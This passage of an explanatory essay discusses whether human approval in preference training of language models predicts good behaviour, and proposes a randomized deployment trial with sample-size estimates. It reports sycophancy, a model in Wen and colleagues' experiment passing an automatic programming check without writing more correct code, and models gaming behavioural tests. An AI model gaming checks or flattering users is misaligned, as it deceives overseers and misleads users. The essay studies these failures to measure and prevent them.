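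Personalisation could also worsen sycophancy, since a user who likes to hear that they are right would be told so more often. Researchers can at least report win rates separately for different groups and kinds of request. They also have to distinguish disagreements about taste, such as whether honest feedback should be blunt or gentle, from disagreements about fact, which a majority vote can't settle.

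### Gains from preference training, and gamed tests

Still, when people can judge what they read, training on their judgement usually improves it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, OpenAI's InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a well-matched reward model also improved the policy on ordinary tests. Singhal and colleagues found that more than half of the reward gain on technical questions remained after they accounted for length. OpenAI also says that the main reward signal for GPT-4o had restrained sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence.

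Tests outside the reward model have weaknesses too. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming reward came from an automatic check, and the model learned to pass it without writing more correct programs. Tests of behaviour can fail in the same way once a team trains against them or uses them to choose between versions. For example, a model can do well on a test of sycophancy by contradicting everyone. Similarly, when Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias from reward models, they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without losing helpful agreement or giving up something else.

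A behavioural test is more convincing when it checks for opposite faults, when the developers haven't used it for tuning, and when someone verifies the facts instead of asking whether the answer seems right. But approval can reveal problems that no one wrote a test for, as users' reactions to GPT-4o did in the first days after its release.

### Evidence from deployment

To find out whether approval predicts good behaviour, a developer could train two policies from the same starting model with different methods and assign users to them at random. The trial would have to last weeks, so that people could discover whether the advice worked. The developer would record approval as usual, but would also measure outcomes fixed in advance:

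- whether factual claims were correct, according to experts with enough time to check them;
- whether agents' reports matched the logs of what they did;
- whether users still thought well of the advice after acting on it;
- how often conversations in sensitive areas, such as health, went badly wrong.

Detecting a change in the rate of serious failures takes far more data than detecting a difference in win rate. About 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of votes. If serious failures rose from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1.5 in 1,000, the same chance of detecting the change would require about 78,000 conversations with each model, and someone would have to identify the failures. A user trial large enough to show that people like a model can therefore be far too small to show that it harms some of them.

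Such a trial also raises ethical concerns. Experts would need to read private conversations, with users' consent, and the developer would need to stop the trial early if one model proved harmful. Comparing a single pair of policies wouldn't show whether more approval generally means better outcomes. If developers published results for a few dozen pairs, researchers could count how often the policy with more approval also had the better outcomes, and identify the kinds of task where it didn't.
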